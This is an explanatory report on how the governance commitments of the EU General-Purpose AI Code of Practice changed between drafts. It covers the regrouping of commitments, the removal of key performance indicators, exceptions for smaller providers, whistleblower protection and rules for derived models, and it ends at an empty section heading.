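# How the governance commitments in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI changed in its second and third drafts

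## The Code, Working Group 4 and the regrouping of its commitments

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary text that companies can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. It covers AI models that other companies can build into many different products, including the models behind the best-known chatbots. Thirteen independent experts, the Chairs and Vice-Chairs of four working groups (together, "the Chairs"), wrote three drafts and the final version between October 2024 and July 2025.

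A short part of the Code applies to providers of general-purpose models generally. A much longer part applies only to the few companies whose models are capable enough to pose systemic risk as the Act defines it. The rules in this longer part cover risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance. The governance rules deal with who in the company is responsible for the risk, who checks their work, what the company tells regulators and what it publishes.

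### The duties in the AI Act

Under Article 51, a model can qualify as a systemic-risk model in two ways. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model is legally presumed to have them once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The second is for the European Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

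Under Article 52(1), a provider whose model has high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Article 55(1) then adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
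- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

Those four duties don't mention boards, risk officers or internal audits. Recital 114, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, links them to governance by giving "accountability and governance processes" as an example of a risk-management policy. The Chairs quoted it in a footnote to Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). So some governance rules have a firmer legal basis than others. Incident reporting, notification, documentation and whistleblowing are each based on an article of the Act, but the rules on who in the company is responsible, on checking the company's own safety policy and on bringing in outside assessors rest on the general duty to assess and mitigate risk. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by the same thirteen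 people, the Chairs recorded providers' complaints that publishing risk reports went beyond the Act.

Article 56 provides for the Code. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, organised the drafting. It assesses the Code's adequacy together with the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Following the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence of it, a point the Chairs kept in the preamble of every draft. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may instead demonstrate compliance by other means.

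### Who wrote it, and how fast

The AI Office chose the Chairs for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and divided the work among four groups:

- Working Group 1, on transparency and copyright, under Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert
- Working Group 2, on assessing systemic risk, under Matthias Samwald
- Working Group 3, on technical mitigation of systemic risk, under Yoshua Bengio
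- Working Group 4, on governance, under Marietje Schaake, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as Vice-Chairs

Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and provider workshops, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

The drafting moved quickly. A public consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions, and the Chairs began work in October. They published the first draft on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to comment, which drew 354 submissions. The second draft came out on 19 December, three weeks after that comment deadline, and drew 336. Working Group 4 met to discuss it on 16 January 2025, the day after written comments closed. The Commission had expected a third draft in the week of 17 February, but the Chairs did not finish the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code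 of Practice* (2025) until 11 March. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March. The final Code was due by 2 May and appeared on 10 July.

The survey totals cover the whole Code, so they don't show how many people commented on governance. The timetable better explains the regrouping of the commitments, which was largely structural work that the Chairs had postponed. In December they admitted that they had spent their time refining individual provisions "rather than ensuring all the parts of the Code seamlessly fit together". In March they named streamlining the structure among their main aims.

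### What Working Group 4 started with

The first draft contained eight governance Measures, numbered 15 to 22. Several of them refer to two documents that run through the whole Code. One is the Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide policy on how the provider assesses and limits systemic risk. The other is a report on the risks of a single model, which the second draft renamed the Safety and Security Model Report. In plain words, signatories would:

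- **15, ownership:** give executives and the board responsibility and resources for systemic risk;
- **16, adherence and adequacy:** check once a year whether the Framework is good enough and whether the company follows it, and show the board the result;
- **17, independent experts:** let outsiders test models before and after release;
- **18, serious incidents:** identify, document and report them, and prepare responses in advance;
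- **19, whistleblowing:** set up channels and protections, and tell staff about any AI Office mailbox for complaints;
- **20, notifications:** tell the AI Office about models over the threshold, the Framework, the model reports and any substantial risk that looks likely to materialise;
- **21, documentation:** keep evidence of having followed the Code and the Act, for the AI Office on request;
- **22, public transparency:** publish the Framework and the model reports, with redactions where necessary.

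All eight subjects survived into the third draft, under new numbers and often new names.

### From 22 headings to 18

The word "Measure" changed meaning between drafts, which can mislead anyone comparing them. The first draft, from November 2024, divided Measures into Sub-Measures. From the second draft in December onward, Commitments are divided into Measures. A Measure in the first draft therefore corresponds to a Commitment in the second.

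The number of top-level headings in the Code fell from 22 to 21 and then to 18. In the first step, Working Group 1's headings on transparency and copyright went from five to two, while the headings on systemic risk rose from 17 to 19 because the Chairs split safety mitigations from security mitigations and added a Commitment on risk evaluation. The number of governance headings stayed at eight.

The third draft kept the two general Commitments and reduced the 19 on systemic risk to 16, removing three headings, each for a different reason.

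The taxonomy of systemic risks, formerly Commitment 3, moved into Appendix 1. In a box in the second draft, the AI Office had suggested that parts of the taxonomy might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those who never sign the Code. Signatories still had to assess every risk on the selected list after the move, although the Chairs cut that list from five types to four.

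Evidence collection, formerly Commitment 10, became part of risk analysis. The Chairs did not explicitly announce this merger, but the headings leave little doubt about it. The old Commitment had twelve Measures, from model-independent evidence to monitoring after release, and Measures II.4.3 to II.4.14 cover the same subjects in the same order.

The Chairs merged Commitment 13, on development and deployment decisions, into risk evaluation, which they renamed "systemic risk acceptance determination". They explained in a note that the two belong together because a company makes such decisions by comparing the risk it has measured with the risk it has said it will accept. The duty to disclose whether outsiders, including governments, have a say in these decisions moved to the Framework instead.

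| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy of risks | 6 | 3 | Appendix 1 |
| Framework | 7 | 4 | II.1 |
| Assessment over the model's life | 11 | 6 | II.2 |
| Risk identification | 8 | 7 | II.3 |
| Risk analysis and evidence | 9, 10 | 8, 10 | II.4 |
| Risk evaluation and deployment decisions | 14 | 9, 13 | II.5 |
| Safety mitigations | 12 | 11 | II.6 |
| Security mitigations | 12 | 12 | II.7 |
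| Model Reports | 13 | 5 | II.8 |
| Assessment of the Framework | 16 | 15 | II.9 |
| Responsibility within the company | 15 | 14 | II.10 |
| External assessment | 17 | 16 | II.11 |
| Serious incidents | 18 | 17 | II.12 |
| Whistleblowing, later non-retaliation | 19 | 18 | II.13 |
| Notifications | 20 | 19 | II.14 |
| Documentation | 21 | 20 | II.15 |
| Public transparency | 22 | 21 | II.16 |

### Governance did not shrink

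Working Group 4's part gained a heading because Model Reports moved into it. The three headings that disappeared came from elsewhere in the Code. The first draft put Model Reports under technical risk mitigation, and the second put them near the front, next to the Framework and outside any of the three groups. The third draft puts them at the head of the governance part. This placement suits their purpose in that draft, where companies use them to explain to the AI Office how they applied their Framework to a given model and why they decided to release it.

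The change looks more dramatic one level below the Commitments, though this depends on what one counts. The figures here include only provisions with their own Measure number (Sub-Measure in the first draft), so a Commitment whose text is not divided into Measures counts as zero. They also exclude KPIs, the indicators of fulfilment that the second draft attached to many provisions.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
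|---|---|---|---|
| Governance headings | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Numbered Measures under them | 12 | 8 | 25 |
| The same, leaving Model Reports out of every draft | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| The same, adding Model Reports to every draft | 20 | 14 | 25 |

The dip in the number of Measures in the second draft is mostly due to layout. Five of the eight governance Commitments had no numbered Measures in that draft, though some ran to a page or more. For the Commitment on responsibility within the company, the Chairs explained that they had merged the Measures into one text to suit firms without a separate board and executive. If each undivided Commitment counts as one Measure, the totals for the three drafts become 14, 13 and 26, and the dip almost disappears.

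The same caution applies to the rise. Leaving Model Reports aside, the third draft has ten more numbered governance Measures than the second. The increase comes entirely from Commitments that previously had none:

- incident reporting went from zero to four;
- responsibility within the company went from zero to three;
- assessment of the Framework went from zero to three;
- public transparency went from zero to one.

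Documentation lost one, which brings the net figure to ten. Some of this is old text, renumbered. For example, the second draft already had a list of what an incident report should contain, and in the third that list has its own Measure. The Chairs also said that they had gathered material from across the Code into the Model Reports Commitment. Other parts are new, such as the fixed deadlines for reporting incidents.

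The numbered Measures on governance and Model Reports rose from 14 in the second draft to 25 in the third, while those in the rest of the systemic-risk rules, excluding the taxonomy, fell from 38 to 37. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) refers to a "more streamlined structure". That is a fair description of the list of Commitments but not of Working Group 4's part, which had more headings and subdivisions than before. This did not necessarily mean more work for companies, since a numbered Measure can be a single sentence or several pages.

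A few provisions left the governance commitments between the first and third drafts. Preparing responses to serious incidents began as a governance Sub-Measure, moved to the Framework in the second draft after respondents said it fitted better elsewhere, and joined the technical safety mitigations in the third. The separate notification of substantial systemic risk no longer had its own number in the second draft and was no longer part of the Commitment in the third.

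### One Safety and Security Section

The third draft also gave the work of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 a common name, the Safety and Security Section. The Commission published it as a separate document, alongside documents on transparency and copyright and one listing all the Commitments. Companies with a systemic-risk model could now find their extra duties in a single file, which other companies could ignore. The section opens with a note signed by all nine Chairs and Vice-Chairs of the three groups.

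These changes were less new than the regrouping makes them look. The first draft already had a joint note from the same three groups and a set of recitals (statements of principle that guide interpretation) common to all their rules. By the second draft, the taxonomy was also in the same part of the Code as the rest. The Framework already covered governance before March 2025, because the second draft would have required signatories to document in the Framework their procedures for Commitments 6 to 21, which included every governance Commitment. The third draft made this explicit by naming "governance risk mitigation" in the opening Commitment.

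The main addition was a glossary of 33 terms. It matters for governance because several duties depend on terms that companies could otherwise interpret in their own favour. For instance, an assessor is "independent" only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. "Management body" means the highest or top management levels of an institution.

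After the opening Commitment on the Framework, the new section is still divided according to the remits of the three groups, into risk assessment (II.2 to II.5), technical mitigation (II.6 and II.7) and governance (II.8 to II.16). Governance kept its own heading and now accounts for nine of the sixteen Commitments. The Chairs changed the order within it, so that assessment of the Framework now directly follows Model Reports and comes before the allocation of responsibility.

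### The final Code and where it stands

The final Code, published in July 2025, consolidated the commitments further than the drafts had. It has three chapters, with one Commitment each on transparency and copyright and ten on safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, again lists all nine people from Working Groups 2 to 4. Its Commitments run in one series, with no separate heading for governance.

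After the third draft, a regrouping broke up governance as a separate part of the Code, and several of Working Group 4's provisions now sit inside other Commitments. Measure 1.3, on keeping the Framework up to date, includes assessing it, and Measure 1.4 covers sending it to the AI Office. The Framework must also describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, access for outside evaluators after release belongs to post-market monitoring under risk analysis. Commitments 7 to 10 remain from the old block and cover Model Reports, responsibility within the company (which absorbed whistleblower protection), serious incidents, and documentation and publication.

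The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. By that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had declined to sign. According to the timetable artificialintelligenceact.eu gave in July 2025, the Commission would be able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls from 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 would have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In the third draft, the Chairs recommended that the AI Office have the Code reviewed every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. They also wanted a faster procedure for emergencies but had not worked out its details.

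## How key performance indicators were added and then removed

Key performance indicators (KPIs) were the lowest level in the early drafts of the Code, below Commitments and Measures. The Commitments and Measures set out what a company promised to do, and the KPIs were used to judge whether it had done so. For example, one Commitment in the second draft was to publish the Framework, and a KPI under it was to publish each new version within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office. In principle, a company could miss that deadline and still argue that it had kept the Commitment.

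The idea comes from Article 56 of the AI Act, under which codes of practice should contain KPIs "as appropriate". In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs described KPIs as "evidencing compliance" with the levels above them, but they wrote none for governance. They put the gap down to lack of time. A month later, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they listed 23 for governance, under five of the eight Commitments:

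- responsibility within the company (3)
- assessment of the Framework (5)
- external assessment (6, all on testing after release)
- whistleblowing (6)
- public transparency (3)

Incident reporting, notifications and documentation had no KPIs, again for lack of time. The Chairs called the whole list preliminary and asked for comments. They also headed each governance list "Potential Key Performance Indicators", but did not describe the copyright KPIs as potential.

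In March 2025 the Chairs deleted every KPI in the Code. They wrote in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final version. Some of the related duties became stricter.

### One Commitment through three drafts

The change is clearest in the rules on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. The first draft gave executives and the board one short duty each, with a risk committee as the only example of how to fulfil them. The Chairs asked readers whether to add more examples of what would count as adherence.

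The second draft had many more key performance indicators. Its Commitment 14 distinguished three groups in a company: those whose core business may create the risk, those who oversee and support how the risk is managed, and those who provide independent assurance that it is managed adequately. This follows the Three Lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Under that model, the managers who run a business own its risks, specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board. At an AI company, these might be the head of research, a Chief Risk Officer and a head of internal audit. The purpose is to ensure that the people who want to release a model are not the only ones judging whether it is safe.

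Three KPIs accompanied the Commitment, with lighter versions of the first two for small companies:

- **KPI 14.1:** The company has a Chief Risk Officer or equivalent, supported by a well-staffed risk function.
- **KPI 14.2:** Part of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, has the responsibility and resources to oversee systemic risk. It has access to at least everything the company documents for the AI Office, and an internal audit function reports directly to it.
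- **KPI 14.3:** The company's assessment of its own Framework concludes that it has allocated responsibility and resources appropriately.

An outsider could check most of what the first two KPIs measure against an organisation chart and a few board papers. KPI 14.3 is much weaker evidence because it could depend on the company's assessment of itself.

In the third draft, the Chairs turned this material into Commitment II.10, with separate Measures on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. They also introduced a presumption of compliance, under which a company that does certain listed things is considered to have fulfilled the Measure unless there is reason to think otherwise. A company could qualify for this presumption in two ways under the Measure on responsibilities.

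One was to follow any of four existing documents. Two were international standards, ISO 31000 on risk management in general and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies the same approach to AI. The other two were the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Three Lines model itself.

The alternative was to set up all of the following roles:

- **Oversight:** a specific board committee oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
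- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, supports and monitors that work and must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, with the help of an audit function that is independent of the executives.

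Much of KPIs 14.1 and 14.2 remained in these roles. One part became stricter, because KPI 14.1 had not prevented the Chief Risk Officer from also running research. However, the board lost its explicit access to everything the company documents for the AI Office, and KPI 14.3 disappeared.

The list of standards loosened the rules more than either of those losses did. Following one standard was enough, and ISO 31000 offers guidelines for any organisation facing any kind of risk. A company could probably follow its advice on responsibilities without appointing a Chief Risk Officer or creating a board committee. Companies could also try to show compliance in a third way, because the Chairs described the listed options as "specific (though not exclusive)".

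### The arguments for and against KPIs

The Chairs made the main argument for KPIs in the plans at the front of the first two drafts. They said KPIs would help give providers a clear understanding of how to meet a Measure. The Chairs could also attach more KPIs to the Measures for the most severe risks, and they wanted KPIs that could be updated quickly as the technology changed. They added the KPIs to Commitment 14 partly because some respondents to the first draft had asked for robust oversight, including internal audit.

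Key performance indicators make a commitment easier to check. The AI Office can find out whether a company has a Chief Risk Officer, but it would find it much harder to decide whether the company has allocated "appropriate levels of responsibility", which is what the Commitment asked for.

Some stakeholders, whom the Chairs did not name, found Commitment 14 too prescriptive. According to the Chairs' note in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this was partly because some of them had read the KPIs as compulsory, "which was not our intention in drafting". The Chairs were also often asked to specify which existing standards a company could use to demonstrate compliance. They gave Commitment II.10 its new structure to address both points.

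The misreading was understandable because the Chairs' plan for the second draft had described attaching several KPIs to a Measure as a way of "requiring" providers to act. Some KPIs also read like rules. The one on whistleblower policies, for instance, listed five things that such a policy "will include". Companies might have treated even a clearly optional list as a checklist, since any company that ignored it would have had to explain why.

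Providers in particular also argued that the second draft's assessments of the Framework would create too much paperwork for too little reduction in risk. This is the closest the Chairs' notes come to recording a complaint about box-ticking, and some KPIs were open to that criticism. One KPI counted "a positive result" from the company's assessments of its Framework as a success, which would give the company a reason to prefer a lenient assessor. The Chairs had warned in both plans that KPIs should be hard to circumvent, but a company could circumvent this one by choosing such an assessor.

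These are good reasons to rewrite particular KPIs and state plainly that they are optional, but weaker reasons to abolish all of them. The Chairs explained the change to Commitment II.10 in some detail, but for the Code as a whole they offered little explanation beyond the remark about sharper reporting. Reporting can only partly replace KPIs, because the AI Office can learn from it what a company has done but still needs some standard for deciding whether that was enough.

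In a legal news summary, LexisNexis (2025) described the third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to expectations focused on results. That description fits the opening of Commitment II.10, where the Chairs stated a goal and left companies some choice about how to reach it, but it fits the details less well because the four roles are at least as specific as the KPIs they replaced.

### What happened to the other 20 governance KPIs

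The Chairs did not publish a list matching the old KPIs to the new text, so working out what happened to each one takes some judgement. On a reasonable reading, the Chairs dropped twelve KPIs, loosened five and turned three into duties.

| Fate in the third draft | KPIs from the second draft |
|---|---|
| Dropped (12) | Three deadlines for publishing Frameworks, Model Reports and summaries; five of the six KPIs on whistleblowing; a positive result from the company's assessments; a positive result from an external auditor; bug bounty programmes; access for outside researchers within 30 days of a request |
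| Loosened (5) | Assessments every six months; fixing problems by a set point; a Framework as rigorous as those of similar providers; every independent test result in the Model Report; yearly campaigns to tell staff about whistleblowing |
| Turned into duties (3) | Published terms of access for outside researchers; legal protection for those researchers; a limit on how long they must wait before publishing |

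Most of the loosened KPIs remained in a weaker form. The six-monthly assessment became a yearly one, with an earlier assessment if circumstances changed materially. Companies would still update the Framework in light of the findings, but at no set time. They would take published Frameworks into account when improving their own, instead of matching other providers' rigour. The Chairs added a possible recital stating that a Framework need not be the most detailed, thorough or conservative one.

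Several KPIs only repeated what the Commitment or Measure above them already required, such as the six-monthly interval, the inclusion of outside test results and the legal protection for researchers. Deleting these KPIs did not by itself change what the Code required. Those requirements became looser only where the Chairs also rewrote the Commitment or Measure.

The publication deadlines were a more serious loss because they appeared only in the KPIs. The second draft would have given companies five days after releasing a model to publish its Model Report. Under the third, they could satisfy the Measure by publishing the report or a summary at some point after release. Two days after the third draft came out, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary from the company that hosts many openly available models, called the overall reduction in transparency requirements "concerning for smaller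 actors". This criticism was of the draft in general, but the missing deadlines are an example of that reduction.

### Two rules that became stricter

Risk culture means the habits and incentives that determine whether staff raise problems and whether managers listen. In the second draft, the Chairs "encouraged" companies to promote a healthy risk culture. In the third, they wrote that companies "shall" do so and gave examples of what it looks like: leaders set the tone, staff can challenge decisions, the company rewards caution, and anonymous surveys find that employees know how to report concerns and feel comfortable doing so.

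These examples look a lot like KPIs, and the survey is more informative than several of the official KPIs were. But the duty was easier to meet than the word "shall" suggests, because the examples were optional and a company could again earn the presumption of compliance by following ISO or NIST guidance. The Chairs also asked that staff be neither inappropriately risk-seeking nor inappropriately risk-averse.

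The third draft also turned an optional KPI, on when outside researchers could publish their findings, into a requirement. Researchers who test a released model usually warn the company before they publish, so that it has time to fix the problem. The KPI in the second draft was a policy of letting them publish after 60 days. The third draft required the company's disclosure process to limit the wait to 30 days at most, unless publication would significantly increase systemic risk.

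The final Code partly reversed this gain. In it, Samwald and colleagues set the limit at 30 business days, or about six weeks, and allowed a longer delay where "exceptionally necessary". This remains a duty, and the limit is still shorter than 60 days.

The evidence that the commitments were softened is mixed. Companies gained more freedom over how to organise themselves and when to publish, but researchers gained a firmer right to publish sooner. None of the 23 KPIs was meant to be binding, so removing them was a smaller legal change than it appears. The removal mattered more in practice, because it left the AI Office and the public with fewer specific things to check.

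### The final Code and what companies have published

The rules on responsibility became Commitment 8 in the final Code. Samwald and colleagues kept the four roles but removed the list of standards, which had offered the easiest way to gain the presumption of compliance in the third draft. In a recital, they wrote only that companies "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the same matters. A company that wants the presumption now has to set up all four roles, as appropriate to the risks from its models.

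The roles became more flexible. One or more "suitable independent bodies" can provide oversight instead of a board committee. The executive who supports and monitors risk management still must not run research or product development, but no longer needs a central risk function. The rules on audit loosened most. The third draft required the audit function to be independent of the executives and to follow industry best practice. The final text allows an "equivalent" to an audit function and requires only that the company's internal assurance be "appropriate".

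Risk culture remained a duty, now in Measure 8.3. The Chairs, who had abolished KPIs four months earlier, list seven examples that they call "indicators", including the staff survey and protection from retaliation.

The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compares these rules with the published policies of eight AI companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The table summarises the institute's findings on the other five companies, whose policies were dated between April and September 2025.

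| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Internal safety and compliance councils | A leadership team, membership unclear | No body identified |
| Support and monitoring | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | AGI Safety Council | Unclear | No body identified, but individual risk owners |
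| Audit | Audits of the security programme | Independent audits of security controls | Only as an example of a safeguard | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Raising concerns | Anonymous channels to the officer and the board | A policy for reporting and investigating concerns | Not in the framework | Not in the framework | Staff may go to government agencies |

Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to the Code on oversight. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, but the board committee can then reverse the leadership's decision. Audit is the weakest area. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the audits mainly concern security, whereas the Code calls for assurance about how the company manages systemic risk as a whole.

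These comparisons are limited because Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies predate the final Code, Google DeepMind's entries on oversight and monitoring come from an earlier version of its framework, and Meta never signed the Code. A company may also have arrangements that it has disclosed only to the AI Office. Timing is a weaker excuse for xAI, which published its policy on 20 August 2025, after the final Code had appeared and the rules had begun to apply. xAI had signed the chapter containing Commitment 8, yet the institute found no oversight body or mention of audit in its policy.

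## How the drafts treated smaller providers

The KPIs on responsibility came in two versions, one for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and one for everyone else. The Chairs justified this by proportionality, which they used to mean both proportionality to risk, where a company does more for a more dangerous model, and proportionality to size, where a company with fewer people and less money gets simpler ways to comply.

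The AI Act provides a broader legal basis for adjusting the Code's commitments to risk than to provider size. Article 56(2)(d) requires the Code's measures for assessing and managing systemic risk to be proportionate to the risks. Article 56(5) requires only that KPIs and reporting commitments reflect differences in size and capacity. It does not cover easing the requirements for small companies to test their models or protect them from theft.

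Simpler compliance for small companies can conflict with thorough risk assessment, because a start-up can train a model as dangerous as a large company's. In one recital, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a provider's lack of expertise as a reason for more thorough risk assessment, but also says that SMEs should have simplified ways to comply where appropriate. Both points apply to a small company with no specialists in biological weapons, and the recital does not say which should take priority.

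### From an open question to a list of exceptions

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included provider size as a principle but did not vary the governance duties by size. The Chairs asked under Measure 15, on responsibility within the company, whether and how those duties should vary with provider size. They also asked how the AI Office could help SMEs arrange outside assessments and what kind of template would make documentation cheaper for smaller providers.

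ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, answered the AI Office's survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), on 28 November 2024, the day comments closed. It asked for clearly defined proportionality measures for SMEs and ready-made templates. For documentation, it wanted regulators to accept tiers of compliance based on both company size and model risk.

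The Chairs introduced tiers by size a month later, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under KPIs 14.1 and 14.2, an SME would need only one executive responsible for managing risk, with enough staff and time to do it, and some board members to oversee the work. It would not need a Chief Risk Officer or an internal audit function. Using KPIs for this fitted Article 56(5) well, but no KPI was binding, so the SME versions only relaxed an expectation.

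When the Chairs deleted the KPIs in March 2025, they moved the relief for SMEs into the Measures. Their new glossary defined an SME as a company with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover under €50 million or a balance sheet total under €43 million. A company that belongs to a larger group may have to count the group's staff and finances too.

The third draft's Safety and Security Section contains six exceptions for SMEs:

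| Measure | What changed for an SME |
|---|---|
| II.4.5, rigorous evaluations | If it could not meet the scientific quality standards, it could agree an alternative with the AI Office |
| II.4.7, models as part of systems | Its efforts to get information from customers could reflect its size and capacity |
| II.4.8, representative evaluations | If it could not work with relevant stakeholders, it had to ask the AI Office for help |
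| II.4.10, sharing tools | It had to try to use the tools that larger companies shared, but did not have to share its own |
| II.8.3, Model Report | It could leave out five items |
| II.10.1, responsibilities | It could earn the presumption of compliance with simpler roles |

Measure II.4.9 also let companies of any size adjust their exploratory research to the size of their organisation.

The five items that an SME could leave out of its Model Report were:

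- why each evaluation counts as state-of-the-art;
- whether the results are valid and reproducible;
- how well each evaluation covers the model's expected uses;
- findings from exploratory research and open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws without a fixed script;
- which tools, practices or data the company has shared, and with whom.

Apart from the last, these exceptions mostly reduced how much SMEs had to write. An SME still had to run state-of-the-art evaluations, for instance, but did not have to explain why they were state of the art. Nine other items in the same Measure, including the limitations of the evaluations and of the company's safeguards, applied to all providers.

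The simpler roles for SMEs went further, allowing one board member to oversee systemic risk instead of a committee, and the board to review risk management periodically instead of relying on an audit function. An executive still had to support and monitor the work, but the sentence for SMEs does not repeat the rule that this person must not also run research or product development, so a founder could perhaps do both. That may be unavoidable in a very small company, but it would leave the person who wants to release a model in charge of checking its risks.

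The Chairs made no exceptions based on a provider's size for security, serious incidents, notifications or outside assessment. For security, this is easy to defend, because a stolen model is just as dangerous if a small company trained it.

The final Code extended the relief to small mid-caps, which are companies somewhat larger than SMEs. The Code defines neither group, but in May 2025 the Commission had recommended defining small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet total of up to €129 million. The simpler roles remained for both groups. Both may also reduce the detail in their Model Reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints", which is broader than the old list of five items but harder for the AI Office to check. They may ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations and monitoring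 after release, and the Office "may" provide it. The exception for sharing tools disappeared because the final Code dropped the duty to share them.

### Whistleblowing, where small companies gained a duty

The EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, protects people who report breaches of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to breaches of the Act. Under the first draft, all signatories, regardless of size, would set up whistleblowing channels and protections.

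In the second draft, the Chairs summarised the main obligations of the EU Whistleblower Directive. Companies with more than 50 employees would commit to confidential internal reporting channels, a reply to each report within seven days, feedback within three months and protection from retaliation. The Chairs only encouraged companies with fewer than 50 employees to adopt these protections, and hoped in particular that they would prevent retaliation and remind staff every year of any AI Office mailbox for complaints. A company with exactly 50 employees fell into neither group, although the directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have internal reporting channels.

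Stakeholders warned the Chairs that restating the directive could create legal ambiguity if the Code's wording diverged from it. Several SMEs and civil society groups nevertheless wanted the Code to refer to the directive. There was also concern that the directive did not apply to companies with fewer than 50 employees.

In response, the Chairs moved the summary of the directive into a possible recital in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and wrote a much shorter Commitment for companies of every size. Under Commitment II.13, signatories would not retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks from their models. They would also tell workers about the mailbox, if there was one, at least once a year. The Chairs called this a "modest" requirement and derived it from the duty to assess and mitigate systemic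 risk in Article 55(1)(b).

With this change, a company with 40 staff promised to do what it had previously only been encouraged to do. This probably added less protection than the Chairs suggested, because the directive's size threshold applies only to the duty to set up internal channels, and its ban on retaliation covers employers of any size. The promise was still useful because a worker may know about a serious risk even if nobody has broken the law. But it covered only reports to authorities, so it did not protect someone who warned a manager or a journalist. Larger companies no longer promised in the Code to set up internal channels, although the directive still required them to.

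The final Code replaced the promise of non-retaliation with Measure 8.3, which lists non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture. The new wording is more detailed, naming dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments. But it is also weaker, because a company could argue that it has a healthy risk culture based on the other examples. A recital preserves whatever obligations companies have under the directive.

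### Safely derived models

Proportionality to risk depends on the model, regardless of the provider's size. The clearest example in the third draft is the "safely derived model" in Measure II.4.2.

Suppose a company has put model A through the Code's full risk assessment and released it. The company then makes model B, a compressed version that is cheaper to run. Repeating every test on B would probably teach the company very little, so the Chairs wanted it to reuse the analysis of A where possible. It could do so under these conditions:

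- A has met the company's criteria for acceptable risk, is on the market and has shown no material safety or security flaws.
- The company knows enough about A, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards.
- B comes directly from A, for example through compression, further training or distillation (training one model to imitate another).
- B scores no higher than A on benchmarks of general capabilities, within a negligible margin of error.
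- The company has made no changes that it intends, or should expect, to increase B's capabilities or weaken its safeguards.
- The company foresees no new way in which B could cause systemic harm.

If the company let B, but not A, operate a web browser, B could fail the test even if their benchmark scores were identical.

A safely derived model was also exempt from outside assessment before release and from the model-specific adequacy assessment. The company still had to identify the model's risks and explain in the Model Report why the model met the conditions.

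An earlier version of this idea appeared in the second draft, under which a model might not need outside assessment if it was similar to one already on the EU market. Stakeholders asked what counted as similar. The Chairs wrote narrow conditions for safely derived models because they feared that a broad definition would open "a big loop-hole", and they asked for critical feedback.

In practice, the rule suited companies with their own families of models. The Chairs assumed that a company knew enough about its own models and about fully open-source ones, whose weights, code and training data are public. A start-up that adapted a model with public weights but secret training data would have had to show that it knew enough. At first, nobody could have used the rule, because no model had yet been through the Code's process.

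Samwald and colleagues solved that problem in the final Code with a broader category, "similarly safe or safer models". A company can now compare its model with one released before the Code's publication, even if its own model does not derive from that one. The company can ignore minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. If the older model no longer qualifies as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

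This test is closer to the broad similarity test that had worried the Chairs in March, although companies must compare models separately for each systemic risk and allow a safety margin. The benefits are also larger, since a company does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies. Separately, a model is exempt from all of the Code's security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

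### The same model at two companies

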